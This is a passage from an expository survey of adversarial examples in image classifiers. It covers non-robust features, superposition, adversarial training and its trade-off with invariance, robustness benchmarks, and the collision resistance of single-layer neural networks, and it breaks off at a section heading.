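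A second version of the experiment addresses the possibility that the altered photos contain faint traces of features that people do use. It assigns new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog is labeled a cat. The visible content then consistently predicts the wrong class, and a network that relied on it would fail on normal photos. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

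This result also helps explain why attacks made for one network often fool another, because networks trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns. Of five architectures tested, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

Useful features can't be the whole explanation, because random networks have adversarial examples before they have learned anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and later experiments support this. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made attacks that had to fool one network while a group of similar networks still gave the original label. Training on these images gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same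 as guessing.

Crawford and colleagues call such images "adversarial bugs" and describe them as blind spots of one set of weights. Bugs are also fragile. Only 3.9% kept the attacker's label after small random crops, rotations and colour changes, compared with 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples.

To see how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, they measured how far an attack moved the other networks' output, relative to the usual difference between photos of the two classes. Among successful attacks limited to 1/255 per pixel value, 64.3% moved the output by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Nearly all successful attacks at that limit therefore exploit something that separately trained networks share. The measure is valid only if whatever such networks share is a useful feature of the data, which the relabelling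 results support only on average.

### Features that share directions

A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with two units can hold three features in the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. A later layer can read the first feature by computing

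v₁·h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. The two units therefore work well as long as features rarely occur together.

The terms −0.5a₂ and −0.5a₃ are called interference. An attacker can lower the first reading from 1 to 0.6 without changing the first feature by raising the second and third features by 0.4 each. The same overlap produces a collision, because h is (0, 0) both when all three features have strength 1 and when all are absent.

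Interference is one way for small linear effects to accumulate. It makes each reading more sensitive, by an amount that depends on the attacker's limits. If k features are spread evenly over m units, the gradient of a reading is √(k/m) times as long as it would be without overlap. For 100 features in 20 units, that is only about 2.2 times. If the attacker can instead change every feature by the same small amount, the overlaps add up, and the reading in the same example can shift by up to about 21 times as much as it would without overlap.

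In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when fewer were present at a time, so the researchers could control this packing, called superposition, through the data. They measured how much an attack of 10% of the average input's length raised the reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

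Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, ResNet-18, using versions trained against attacks of different sizes. They analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Attacks with many steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, whereas one-step attacks raised it only to 128.

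This evidence is indirect because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 and see whether the model's robustness changed. Reconstruction error may depend on other effects of robust training, and extra active features could be a result of a successful attack rather than its cause.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first posted in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues controlled superposition in classifiers. Each input in their artificial task contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack. A linear network compressed the evidence for k classes into m units and then produced k logits.

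Attacks found by PGD closely matched the best attack predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the predicted attack is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD follows in any linear network.

When the layer had one unit per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With the number of units fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. Shared overlaps also explained when attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was correlated in a way that forced nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

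Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer before the logits of a vision transformer. For each attack, they compared the shifts in the other classes' logits with the shifts predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Successful attacks still existed with ten units, where the ten class directions hardly overlapped, so attacks don't require overlap in the last layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

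### How the explanations fit together

Salvatore and colleagues propose that each class region is so large that every image lies near every class. This nearly restates the problem, since an image lies near the "goose" region exactly when a small change can make the network label it "goose". According to the distance estimate, an image can be this close only if the score difference is small or the gradient is long, and the other explanations offer possible reasons for these conditions. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks. But a network that stopped using faint patterns would also need larger changes before it switched class, so the two accounts are compatible.

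Superposition and non-robust features can also act together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After training on attacked inputs, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced its superposition. The set-up made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. The attacks were a tenth of the average input's length, which was big enough to erase any weak feature.

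None of these causes is both necessary and sufficient for every adversarial example. Random networks are vulnerable without having learned any features. Stevinson and colleagues' network with one unit per class is completely linear and has no adversarial examples.

The explanations differ in what they predict about near-collisions. Linearity predicts them as well as adversarial examples, because a nearly linear score has a large null space, so many large changes to the input barely affect it. Superposition also predicts both, because when a network has more features than units, some combinations of features must cancel. Large class regions contain many unrecognisable images, which are near-collisions if their outputs nearly match. Non-robust features make near-collisions possible, since two different photos can contain the same faint pattern, but a network could use such patterns without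 ignoring the visible ones. This kind of near-collision also requires the network to leave visible evidence unused, as Jacobsen and colleagues found.

### Experiments that could separate them

Crawford and colleagues have shown that bugs and shared features respond to different treatments. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest change that could move the shared features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value.

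Removing non-robust features from the training data has proved harder. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by altering unrelated photos to match the training images' activations in an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the resulting images was partly robust. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, its robust accuracy was 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, and most successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same images. Non-robust features had apparently returned, so the experiment doesn't show how vulnerable a network would be without them. Artificial images would give a cleaner test, because their designer could ensure that no faint pattern predicts the label.

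To test the superposition explanation, researchers could widen the layers of an image classifier while keeping its training data and accuracy the same, check that the features overlap less, and measure the distance to the decision boundary. The distance should grow if interference is the main cause, but stay about the same if the main cause is faint but useful patterns, which would still be in the data. Counting near-collisions in the same networks would show whether the two failures decline together.

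## Does training against tiny changes remove near-collisions?

The most widely used defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which attacks a network while it learns. For each training image x with correct label y, an attack such as PGD searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of

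max L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where f is the network and L is the loss. With ten attack steps per image, each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the attack used in training may miss the worst change. A certified defence proves, for a given image, that no permitted change can alter the label. One common method passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. If a value lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and its weight is 2, the product lies between 0.2 and 1.8. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible logit for the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit for every other class.

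Both defences are designed to keep the label constant throughout the epsilon ball, which is right only if every image in the ball has the same correct label.

### A ball that contains another digit

MNIST digits consist almost entirely of black pixels (0) and white pixels (1), and researchers often allow each value to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4. Suppose this limit, ε, is 0.4 and the original image is a handwritten 1. We can dim its stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw the missing strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.4. No value has changed by more than 0.4, but a person now sees a grey 4. A network that labels the original correctly and gives the same label to every image within ε of it must label this 4 as a 1.

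In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described a simple classifier that fails in this way. It first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black, so changes smaller than 0.5 have no effect on pixels that were already black or white. This makes the classifier very robust, but it also turns the grey 4 and the original 1 into the same image, an exact collision.

The problem doesn't appear in the training data. A clean 4 has white strokes, so it differs from the grey 4 by 0.6 wherever we added a stroke, and the grey 4 lies outside the clean 4's ball. The balls around the clean 1 and the clean 4 don't overlap, so a network can satisfy the requirement for both.

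### Testing real defences on altered digits

To test real defences, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test digits automatically. For each one, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match. One version limits the number of changed pixels. It marks the pixels where the two digits clearly differ, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters as a change to the original. For example, removing the strokes on the left side of an 8 can turn it into a 3. A generative model then helps pick the most convincing candidate. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. Another version blends the original towards its match as far as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

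Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. At least 70% agreed on a new label for 55 of the digits with few changed pixels, 21 of those altered within ε = 0.3, and 37 of those altered within ε = 0.4. When digits were altered by hand within ε = 0.4, 88% got a new label, so the automatic method misses many of the class changes possible within that limit.

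The next table shows how often networks agreed with people on the automatically altered digits that had changed class.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Values changed by up to 0.3 | Values changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white input | 47% | 0% | 8% |

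The defended networks did worse in every column. But the percentages come from few images, and the size of the gap depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the digits with few changed pixels, slightly less than the adversarially trained one.

Comparing networks trained with different values of ε gives stronger evidence. The networks agreed with people less often as ε rose, and even those trained with an ε below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. The invariance also extended to larger changes than the robustness did. A network trained at ε = 0.2 resisted only 6% of ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of class at that size.

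Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified defence, a network proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel value. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 60% of the time (the paper's detailed results give 63%). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

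These low figures follow almost directly from how people labeled the images. People gave a new label to 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them on only 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, whether or not that label is right.

### The trade-off in general form

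The trade-off arises whenever a distance measure places some image of another class closer to an image x than some image of x's own class, as pixel distance can. Let x₂ be the nearest image to x with a different correct label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an image of x's class that is further away. There are then two possibilities:

- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball leaves out x₁, so the defence doesn't stop the network from mislabelling x₁.
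- If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, so a network that is correct at x and constant within the ball must mislabel x₂.

Shifting the handwritten 1 sideways by a pixel changes some pixel values by 1, while turning it into a grey 4 changes none by more than 0.4. Any ε large enough to allow the shift also allows the grey 4.

The argument assumes a single distance measure and a label that is constant throughout the ball. It also doesn't show that robustness within a small, safe ball makes a network more invariant elsewhere, although the word "trade-off" suggests this. With a small ε, x₁ is unprotected, but the network may still label it correctly. The evidence for greater invariance elsewhere is the experiment with different values of ε.

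A network can be too robust and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each input has two features. The first, x₁, defines the correct label and is always +½ for one class and −½ for the other. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 99% of the collected data, but only because the data are unusually tidy. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.9, a classifier that uses x₁ has a robust accuracy of 0%, while one that uses x₂ has 99%. Robust training therefore favours x₂, even though x₁ defines the label.

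One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than one half. It helps identify an 8, and changing pixel values by 0.4 rarely affects it, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

### How robust are current networks?

The limits for photographs are much smaller than 0.4. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists its best results as of July 2026:

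| Dataset | Largest change per value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Both records date from 2024, as do the newest models on the leaderboard. The ImageNet test uses a sample of 5,000 photos, according to *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust networks. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

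These scores count any change of label as an error, even when the original label no longer fits the altered photo, as sometimes happens with CIFAR-10. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photos. Three members of the team and the chatbot GPT-4 then labelled those altered photos. The team judged a photo invalid unless at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 727 photos were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

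For 39% of the invalid photos, most of the people chose the same label as the network, which the benchmark counted as an error. The attack had visibly changed the class, for example by making a horse look like another animal. A network would be scored correct on such a photo only if it kept the original label despite the change, so a perfect score on this benchmark would require some invariance-based adversarial examples even at 8/255.

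The study was small, and its labellers also made mistakes on the original photos. But their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions, so the attack had changed what they saw. If people labelled all the other test photos correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling trends that networks' robust accuracy will level off near the same figure.

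### Which near-collisions does robustness remove?

Some near-collisions, such as those Sabour and colleagues made by slightly altering photos, exist because a network is too sensitive to small changes. If such changes can no longer move the activations far, these near-collisions should disappear.

Other near-collisions exist because a network ignores visible differences, and robustness affects these less directly. In the linear example, adversarial training can move the weights away from faint patterns and towards features that people see. More of the visible differences then change the score. But the null space still has 3,071 dimensions, so training changes which images collide without preventing collisions.

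Robust networks seem to ignore fewer of the differences that matter to people. Their metamers are more recognisable, and Salvatore and colleagues found that their class regions spread in fewer directions. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Engstrom and colleagues had difficulty finding two images of different classes with nearly the same logits in a robust network. This is consistent with the results on altered digits, because two images can get the same label but have clearly different logits. A network can therefore make more invariance-based errors while having fewer near-collisions in its logits.

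Adversarial training doesn't directly teach the network where the boundaries between classes should be outside the epsilon balls. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were insensitive to changes much larger than those used in training. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used human judgments to test this region. For pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet classifiers, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 pictures.

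Each network agreed with people on 49 to 51% of the pictures made so that it and another network would disagree. This result is partly due to the design. Every choice a person makes matches exactly one of the two networks, so the two networks' agreement rates must average 50%. But the design didn't guarantee the experiment's other finding, that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others, even on pictures that all the people labelled alike.

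The results for 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people than the rest. The results show that the boundaries between classes in robust networks still differ from those people draw. Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so we can't tell whether adversarial training helped or hurt. The study also didn't compare pairs of outputs, so we can't read the disagreements as a count of near-collisions.

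### Other remedies

One possible remedy for a network that ignores changes of class is to train it on images that contain such changes. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST with 500 digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues' method and relabelled by ten people. They tested each network on 100 ordinary adversarial examples and on 100 handmade digits that had changed class.

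| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | On adversarial examples | On invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image at once gave the best balance. It lowered ordinary robustness by about 10 points and raised the score on the invariance test by 13, though the ordinary network still did best on that test. The human labels were essential, because the adversarially trained network's invariance score fell to 28% when the researchers used the algorithm's labels instead.

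Tramèr and colleagues tried adding small rotations and shifts to the attack during training, because these changes don't alter a digit's class. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than other adversarially trained networks did, but at large values of ε they still agreed less often than an undefended network. The altered loss that Jacobsen and colleagues proposed in 2018 targets unused evidence directly, but they didn't report how well networks trained with it resist ordinary adversarial examples, as Rauter and colleagues point out.

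Another approach is to replace pixel distance with a measure that better matches human perception, so that the ball fits the class more closely. But if the measure comes from a neural network, two images that collide in that network are at distance zero from each other, so they lie in the same ball however small it is. Training a new network to be constant within such balls would give it the same collisions.

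Reznik and colleagues suggest using generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart. They cite a 2020 study by Golan and colleagues in which such classifiers predicted people's judgements of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images better than ordinary classifiers did. Nobody has yet shown that generative classifiers have more human-like class boundaries on ImageNet. There is some reason to doubt it, because the analysis-by-synthesis network in Tramèr and colleagues' tests is also generative, and it agreed with people less often than the undefended network on all three sets of altered digits.

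## Can finding collisions be made computationally hard?

Training can change which inputs collide, but no defence can remove every collision from a network with fewer possible outputs than inputs. Hash functions, which reduce files of any length to short fingerprints, have the same limitation, so cryptographers design them to make collisions too hard to find. Since 2025, a group of physicists and cryptographers has studied whether a neural network can offer the same protection.

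### Collision resistance

A function is collision resistant if no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs with the same output. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length N. Such an algorithm may occasionally succeed by luck, but its chance of success must fall faster than every fixed power of 1/N as N grows. The definition applies to a function drawn at random from a family because, for any single function with collisions, some short program prints a collision, even if nobody knows which program it is.

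Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, distinguish three tasks, each at most as hard as the one before:

- Inversion: given an output, find an input that produces it.
- Second preimage: given an input, find a different input with the same output.
- Collision finding: find any two different inputs with the same output.

Finding a collision is much easier when the attacker can choose both inputs. With a 128-bit output, random guessing takes about 2^128 attempts to match the output of a given input, but only about 2^64 to find two inputs with the same output, because k inputs form about k²/2 pairs. Other attacks can be much faster than guessing. In 2005, Wang and Yu published a method for finding collisions in MD5, a widely used 128-bit hash function, and in 2017 Stevens and colleagues published the first collision for the full version of its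 successor, SHA-1.

### Why theorists use inputs of +1 and −1

For a single layer with more real-valued inputs than outputs, linear algebra makes it easy to find collisions using the null space of the weight matrix. Restricting every input value to +1 or −1 blocks this method. Two such inputs can differ only by a vector whose entries are all 0, 2 or −2, and a null-space vector found this way almost never has that form.

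Shamir's example in *Deep Neural Cryptography* shows how much real-valued inputs can help an attacker. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for every other input of 0s and 1s. Suppose someone hides a function of this kind with n variables and asks us to find the input of 0s and 1s that gives 1. If we can only try 0s and 1s, we may need about 2ⁿ tries, because each failure rules out only one input. With real numbers, n tries are enough. In each try, we set every variable to 0.5 and then raise one of them by n. The output is positive exactly when the input we are looking for has a 1 in that position.

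### The single-layer model

*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, a June 2026 paper by the same researchers, studies the function

f(x) = φ(Ax),

where x is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and A is a matrix of random weights with m rows, one for each output. The weights are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/n, so for any fixed input each pre-activation follows the standard normal distribution. The activation function φ turns each pre-activation into +1 or −1. The attacker knows A and φ completely but can't change them.

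The density α = m/n is the number of outputs per input. If α is below 1, the function shrinks its input and must have collisions. The margin κ is a pre-activation level above which φ stays constant. The paper considers three activation functions:

- The sign function gives +1 for pre-activations of zero or more and −1 for the rest, so κ is 0.
- The symmetric function gives +1 for pre-activations between −κ and κ, and −1 outside that range.
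- The randomised oscillating function has K random thresholds between −κ and κ for each unit, and its output flips whenever the pre-activation passes one. With thresholds at −1, 0.5 and 2, the output is −1 below −1, then +1 up to 0.5, −1 up to 2, and +1 above that.

The paper's goal is to find extensive collisions, in which the two inputs differ in at least a fraction δ/2 of their positions and at most 1 − δ/2. If δ is 0.1, they differ in between 5% and 95% of positions. The upper limit excludes the trivial collision between x and −x, which always occurs under the symmetric function.

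### Breaking the sign function

A second-preimage attack breaks the sign function. The attacker draws a random input x, computes its output, and searches for any input x′ with the same output. Physicists call this the teacher–student problem, because the student x′ must reproduce the outputs of the teacher x. The approximate message passing algorithm repeatedly revises its estimate of each input value until the estimates fit the required outputs. In practice it solves the problem up to a density of about 1.1, though nobody has proved that it always works.

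The search fails to produce a collision if it returns x itself. The chance of this is at most 2^(m−n), because the search uses only the output, and 2ⁿ inputs share at most 2ᵐ outputs. For n = 1,000 and m = 900, this bound is 2^−100. The attack therefore works at every density below 1, which is the whole range in which the sign function could serve as a hash.

### Pushing both inputs past the margin

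The paper also gives a collision finder that works for any activation function with a constant value above κ, if κ and α are small enough. It is an online algorithm, which means that it reads the matrix one column at a time and fixes the matching position of both inputs, x and y, before it reads the next column. It has three stages:

1. In a first block of columns, it gives x and y opposite signs. If δ is 0.1, this block contains 5% of the columns.
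2. In each later column, it gives x and y the same sign, chosen to raise the pre-activations that are still low.
3. In a final block, it concentrates on the lowest pre-activations until all of them are above κ for both inputs.

Every unit then has the same constant output for x and y, so the two inputs collide. To choose the signs in the second stage, the algorithm records sᵢ, the lower of the two pre-activations at each unit, suitably rescaled. It then picks the sign that tends to reduce the average of e^(−λsᵢ), with λ about 0.8. This term is about 11 for a unit with sᵢ = −3 and only 0.09 for one with sᵢ = 3, so the units with the lowest sᵢ dominate the choice.

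A simpler rule shows how far this can push the pre-activations. Suppose we choose each sign so that the m entries of the column have a positive sum. The entries have a typical size of 1/√n, so the sum averages about 0.8 × √(m/n), and each unit gains about 0.8/√(mn). After n columns, each unit has gained

n × 0.8/√(mn) = 0.8/√α.

If α is 0.01, the average pre-activation is 8, with a random spread of about 1, so nearly every unit exceeds a margin of 4. If α is 0.5, the average is about 1.1, and many units are still below zero. The achievable margins are therefore on the order of 1/√α. For large margins, no input can achieve much more than 0.8/√α. A 2025 algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou can find a single input with a margin as close to this limit as desired, but nobody has adapted it to find collisions.

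The proof for the collision finder guarantees a constant probability of success only at very low densities, since its constants require more than 1,500 inputs per output. In simulations with δ = 0.1, however, the finder still succeeded almost every time at α = 0.16 (about six inputs per output) and κ = 0.03. At α = 0.30 and κ = 0.09, its success rate fell quickly towards zero as the inputs got longer.

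### The overlap gap property

An activation function that keeps oscillating well beyond 1/√α defeats this strategy, because the finder can't push every unit onto the constant part. To show that other strategies fail too, the paper uses the overlap gap property. According to Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), a problem has this property, roughly, when any two good solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between.

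Suppose any two solutions to a problem are either very similar or very different, so that the solutions form small, widely separated clusters. Suppose also that an algorithm is stable, meaning that a slight change to the problem only slightly changes its solution. If we replace the random matrix a little at a time until it is entirely new, the algorithm's output changes in small steps. The solutions for the old and new matrices are unrelated and therefore far apart, so at some point the output must fall in the gap between clusters. If the gap also applies across these related problems, that output is not a solution, and no stable algorithm can solve them all.

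For collisions, each point on the map is a colliding pair (x, y). The overlap between two pairs is

(x₁·x₂ + y₁·y₂) / 2n,

which is 1 when the pairs are identical. The paper proves a version of the gap for groups of r pairs: no r colliding pairs have all their mutual overlaps inside a certain window. If δ is 0.1, the window can run from 0.96 to 0.975, so any two pairs in a forbidden group would differ in between 1.25% and 2% of their positions.

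The proof multiplies the number of groups by the probability that a given group consists entirely of collisions. For α = 0.5 and r = 10, with thresholds so dense that each output behaves like a coin toss, ten pairs all agree at one unit with probability 2^−10, and at all n/2 units with probability 2^(−5n). There are at most 2^(2n) choices for the first pair. The other nine must lie close to it, which leaves about 2^(0.28n) choices for each. This gives about 2^(4.55n) groups, so the expected number of forbidden groups is at most about 2^(−0.45n), which is practically zero when n is large.

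Real thresholds only approximate coin tosses, and the proof requires a great many thresholds. The required K grows like 2ʳr³, which is about a million for r = 10, before other factors.

### What the lower bound covers

From the gap, *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* derives a lower bound on the difficulty of finding collisions. For every density α below 1, there are constants δ and C for which the following holds. If K is odd, n is large enough, and

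κ² ≥ C/α and K ≥ Cκ/√δ,

then every online algorithm finds an extensive collision with a probability that shrinks exponentially as αn grows.

The proof runs the same algorithm on r matrices that share, say, their first 97% of columns. An online algorithm makes its choice for each column before seeing later ones, so its choices for the shared columns are the same every time. The remaining columns are independent, and after a harmless random change of signs the choices for them are unrelated. Any two of the resulting pairs therefore have an overlap close to 0.97, which is inside the forbidden window. If the algorithm succeeds on one matrix with probability p, it succeeds on all r with probability at least pʳ. But success on all r would produce a forbidden group, so p must be tiny.

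The restriction to online algorithms is severe, because a real attacker has the whole matrix from the start and can go back and change any position. The bound doesn't cover the message-passing attack that breaks the sign function, or algebraic, lattice-based or quantum methods.

It also doesn't cover colliding inputs that differ in only a few positions, which would count as a collision in an ordinary hash function. An error-correcting code can exclude these by converting each message into a longer codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many positions. Codes exist that turn about 714 bits into 1,000 and make any two codewords differ in at least 5% of positions. A layer with α = 0.5 then reduces the 1,000 values to 500, so the combined function still shrinks its input. Any collision in the combined function is an extensive collision in the layer.

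### Does the gap make collisions hard for every algorithm?

The researchers conjecture that the hardness extends to all efficient algorithms. That is, for fixed K, κ and δ, there is a density below 1 at and above which no polynomial-time algorithm can find extensive collisions with more than a negligible chance. As stated, the conjecture includes K = 1, where the oscillating function is only a sign function with a shifted threshold. The message-passing attack would probably still work there if κ is small, so the conjecture is more plausible for activation functions with many oscillations.

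An overlap gap alone does not establish such a conjecture. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) proves that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the gap, although standard algorithms solve it quickly. Systems of equations that specify whether each sum is odd or even also have the gap, and Gaussian elimination solves them. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) accepts that the shortest-path example shows the gap is not a general sign of hardness, but notes that the gap still rules out several specific classes of algorithm.

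Research on the binary perceptron, the sign function with inputs of ±1, gives another reason for caution. Physicists had calculated that nearly all inputs with a required output are isolated from one another, and concluded that no efficient algorithm could find one at any density. But an algorithm by Kim and Roche finds inputs with the required output at low densities, as *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) recounts. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) suggests that this is because successful algorithms find the rare inputs that are not isolated. Someone looking for a collision has even more freedom to find such inputs, because they can steer both inputs towards an unusual output, as the collision finder does when it makes every output +1.

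### The symmetric perceptron

The symmetric function is the main open case. If κ is very small, the collision finder can push every pre-activation above κ, so both inputs give −1 everywhere. If κ is very large, nearly every pre-activation lies between −κ and κ, and collisions are again trivial to find. Neither argument works for intermediate κ, for example at κ = 0.675 and α = 0.9. A standard normal number lies between −0.675 and 0.675 half the time, so each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

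Two earlier results suggest that collisions may be hard to find there, but neither settles the question. In 2022, Gamarnik and colleagues proved an overlap gap for the symmetric teacher–student problem at very small κ and α. This is evidence against second-preimage attacks, but an attacker who chooses both inputs isn't limited to those. In 2025, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that finding an input with a given output is at least as hard as certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Their proof applies when the inputs vastly outnumber the outputs, whereas here the two grow in proportion.

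### Two sets of weights that label the data alike

Benedetti and colleagues use "collision" differently in the companion paper, which they first posted in 2025 and published in a physics journal in June 2026. They consider a network with a single unit, which has N weights, each +1 or −1, and labels P data points. Two different weight settings collide if each data point gets the same label under both.

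The formula φ(Ax) describes both papers because a unit computes a dot product, which is the same whichever of the two vectors we call the weights. If each row of A holds the weights of one unit, then x is an input, and a collision is two inputs that give the same outputs in one network. If each row of A is a data point, then x is a set of weights, and a collision is two networks that agree on all the data. In this second reading, the density α is the number of data points per weight. When A is random, results for one reading also hold for the other, but a weight collision doesn't show whether a trained network confuses two images.

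The companion paper uses a square wave, an activation function that flips at every multiple of a fixed width. If the width is very small, any two unrelated weight settings agree on a data point with probability one half. There are about 4ᴺ pairs of settings, so roughly 2^(2N−P) pairs agree on all P data points, and such collisions disappear once the density α = P/N exceeds 2. For groups of five pairs, the overlap gap begins at a density of about 0.77. The researchers conjecture that between densities of 0.77 and 2, collisions exist in enormous numbers but nobody can find them efficiently. The calculation assumes a certain symmetry, which they checked only for groups of two or three pairs with a very fine wave, and through exhaustive searches of small examples.

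They tested the prediction with a version of approximate message passing on a wave of width 0.6. It found collisions only up to a density of about 0.15, while they estimated that the gap starts at about 0.9. This is weak evidence of hardness, because the algorithm failed far below the predicted gap and something else may have stopped it. The algorithm also looked for a match to a random weight setting, which is a second-preimage attack, so the experiment did not test an attacker who can choose both settings.

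Cryptographers already have a similar function, with stronger evidence that its collisions are hard to find. In 1996, Ajtai proposed multiplying an input of 0s and 1s by a random matrix and keeping only the remainders after division by a number q. With suitable parameters, anyone who could find collisions for random matrices could solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems, for which no fast method is known. The neural-network functions have no comparable guarantee. Benedetti and colleagues note that their design resembles a modification of Ajtai's function that known lattice algorithms can break. They argue that their function differs because its hardness doesn't depend on a regular period, and they found a gap for a wave that stops oscillating beyond a certain range.

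### Trained networks are different

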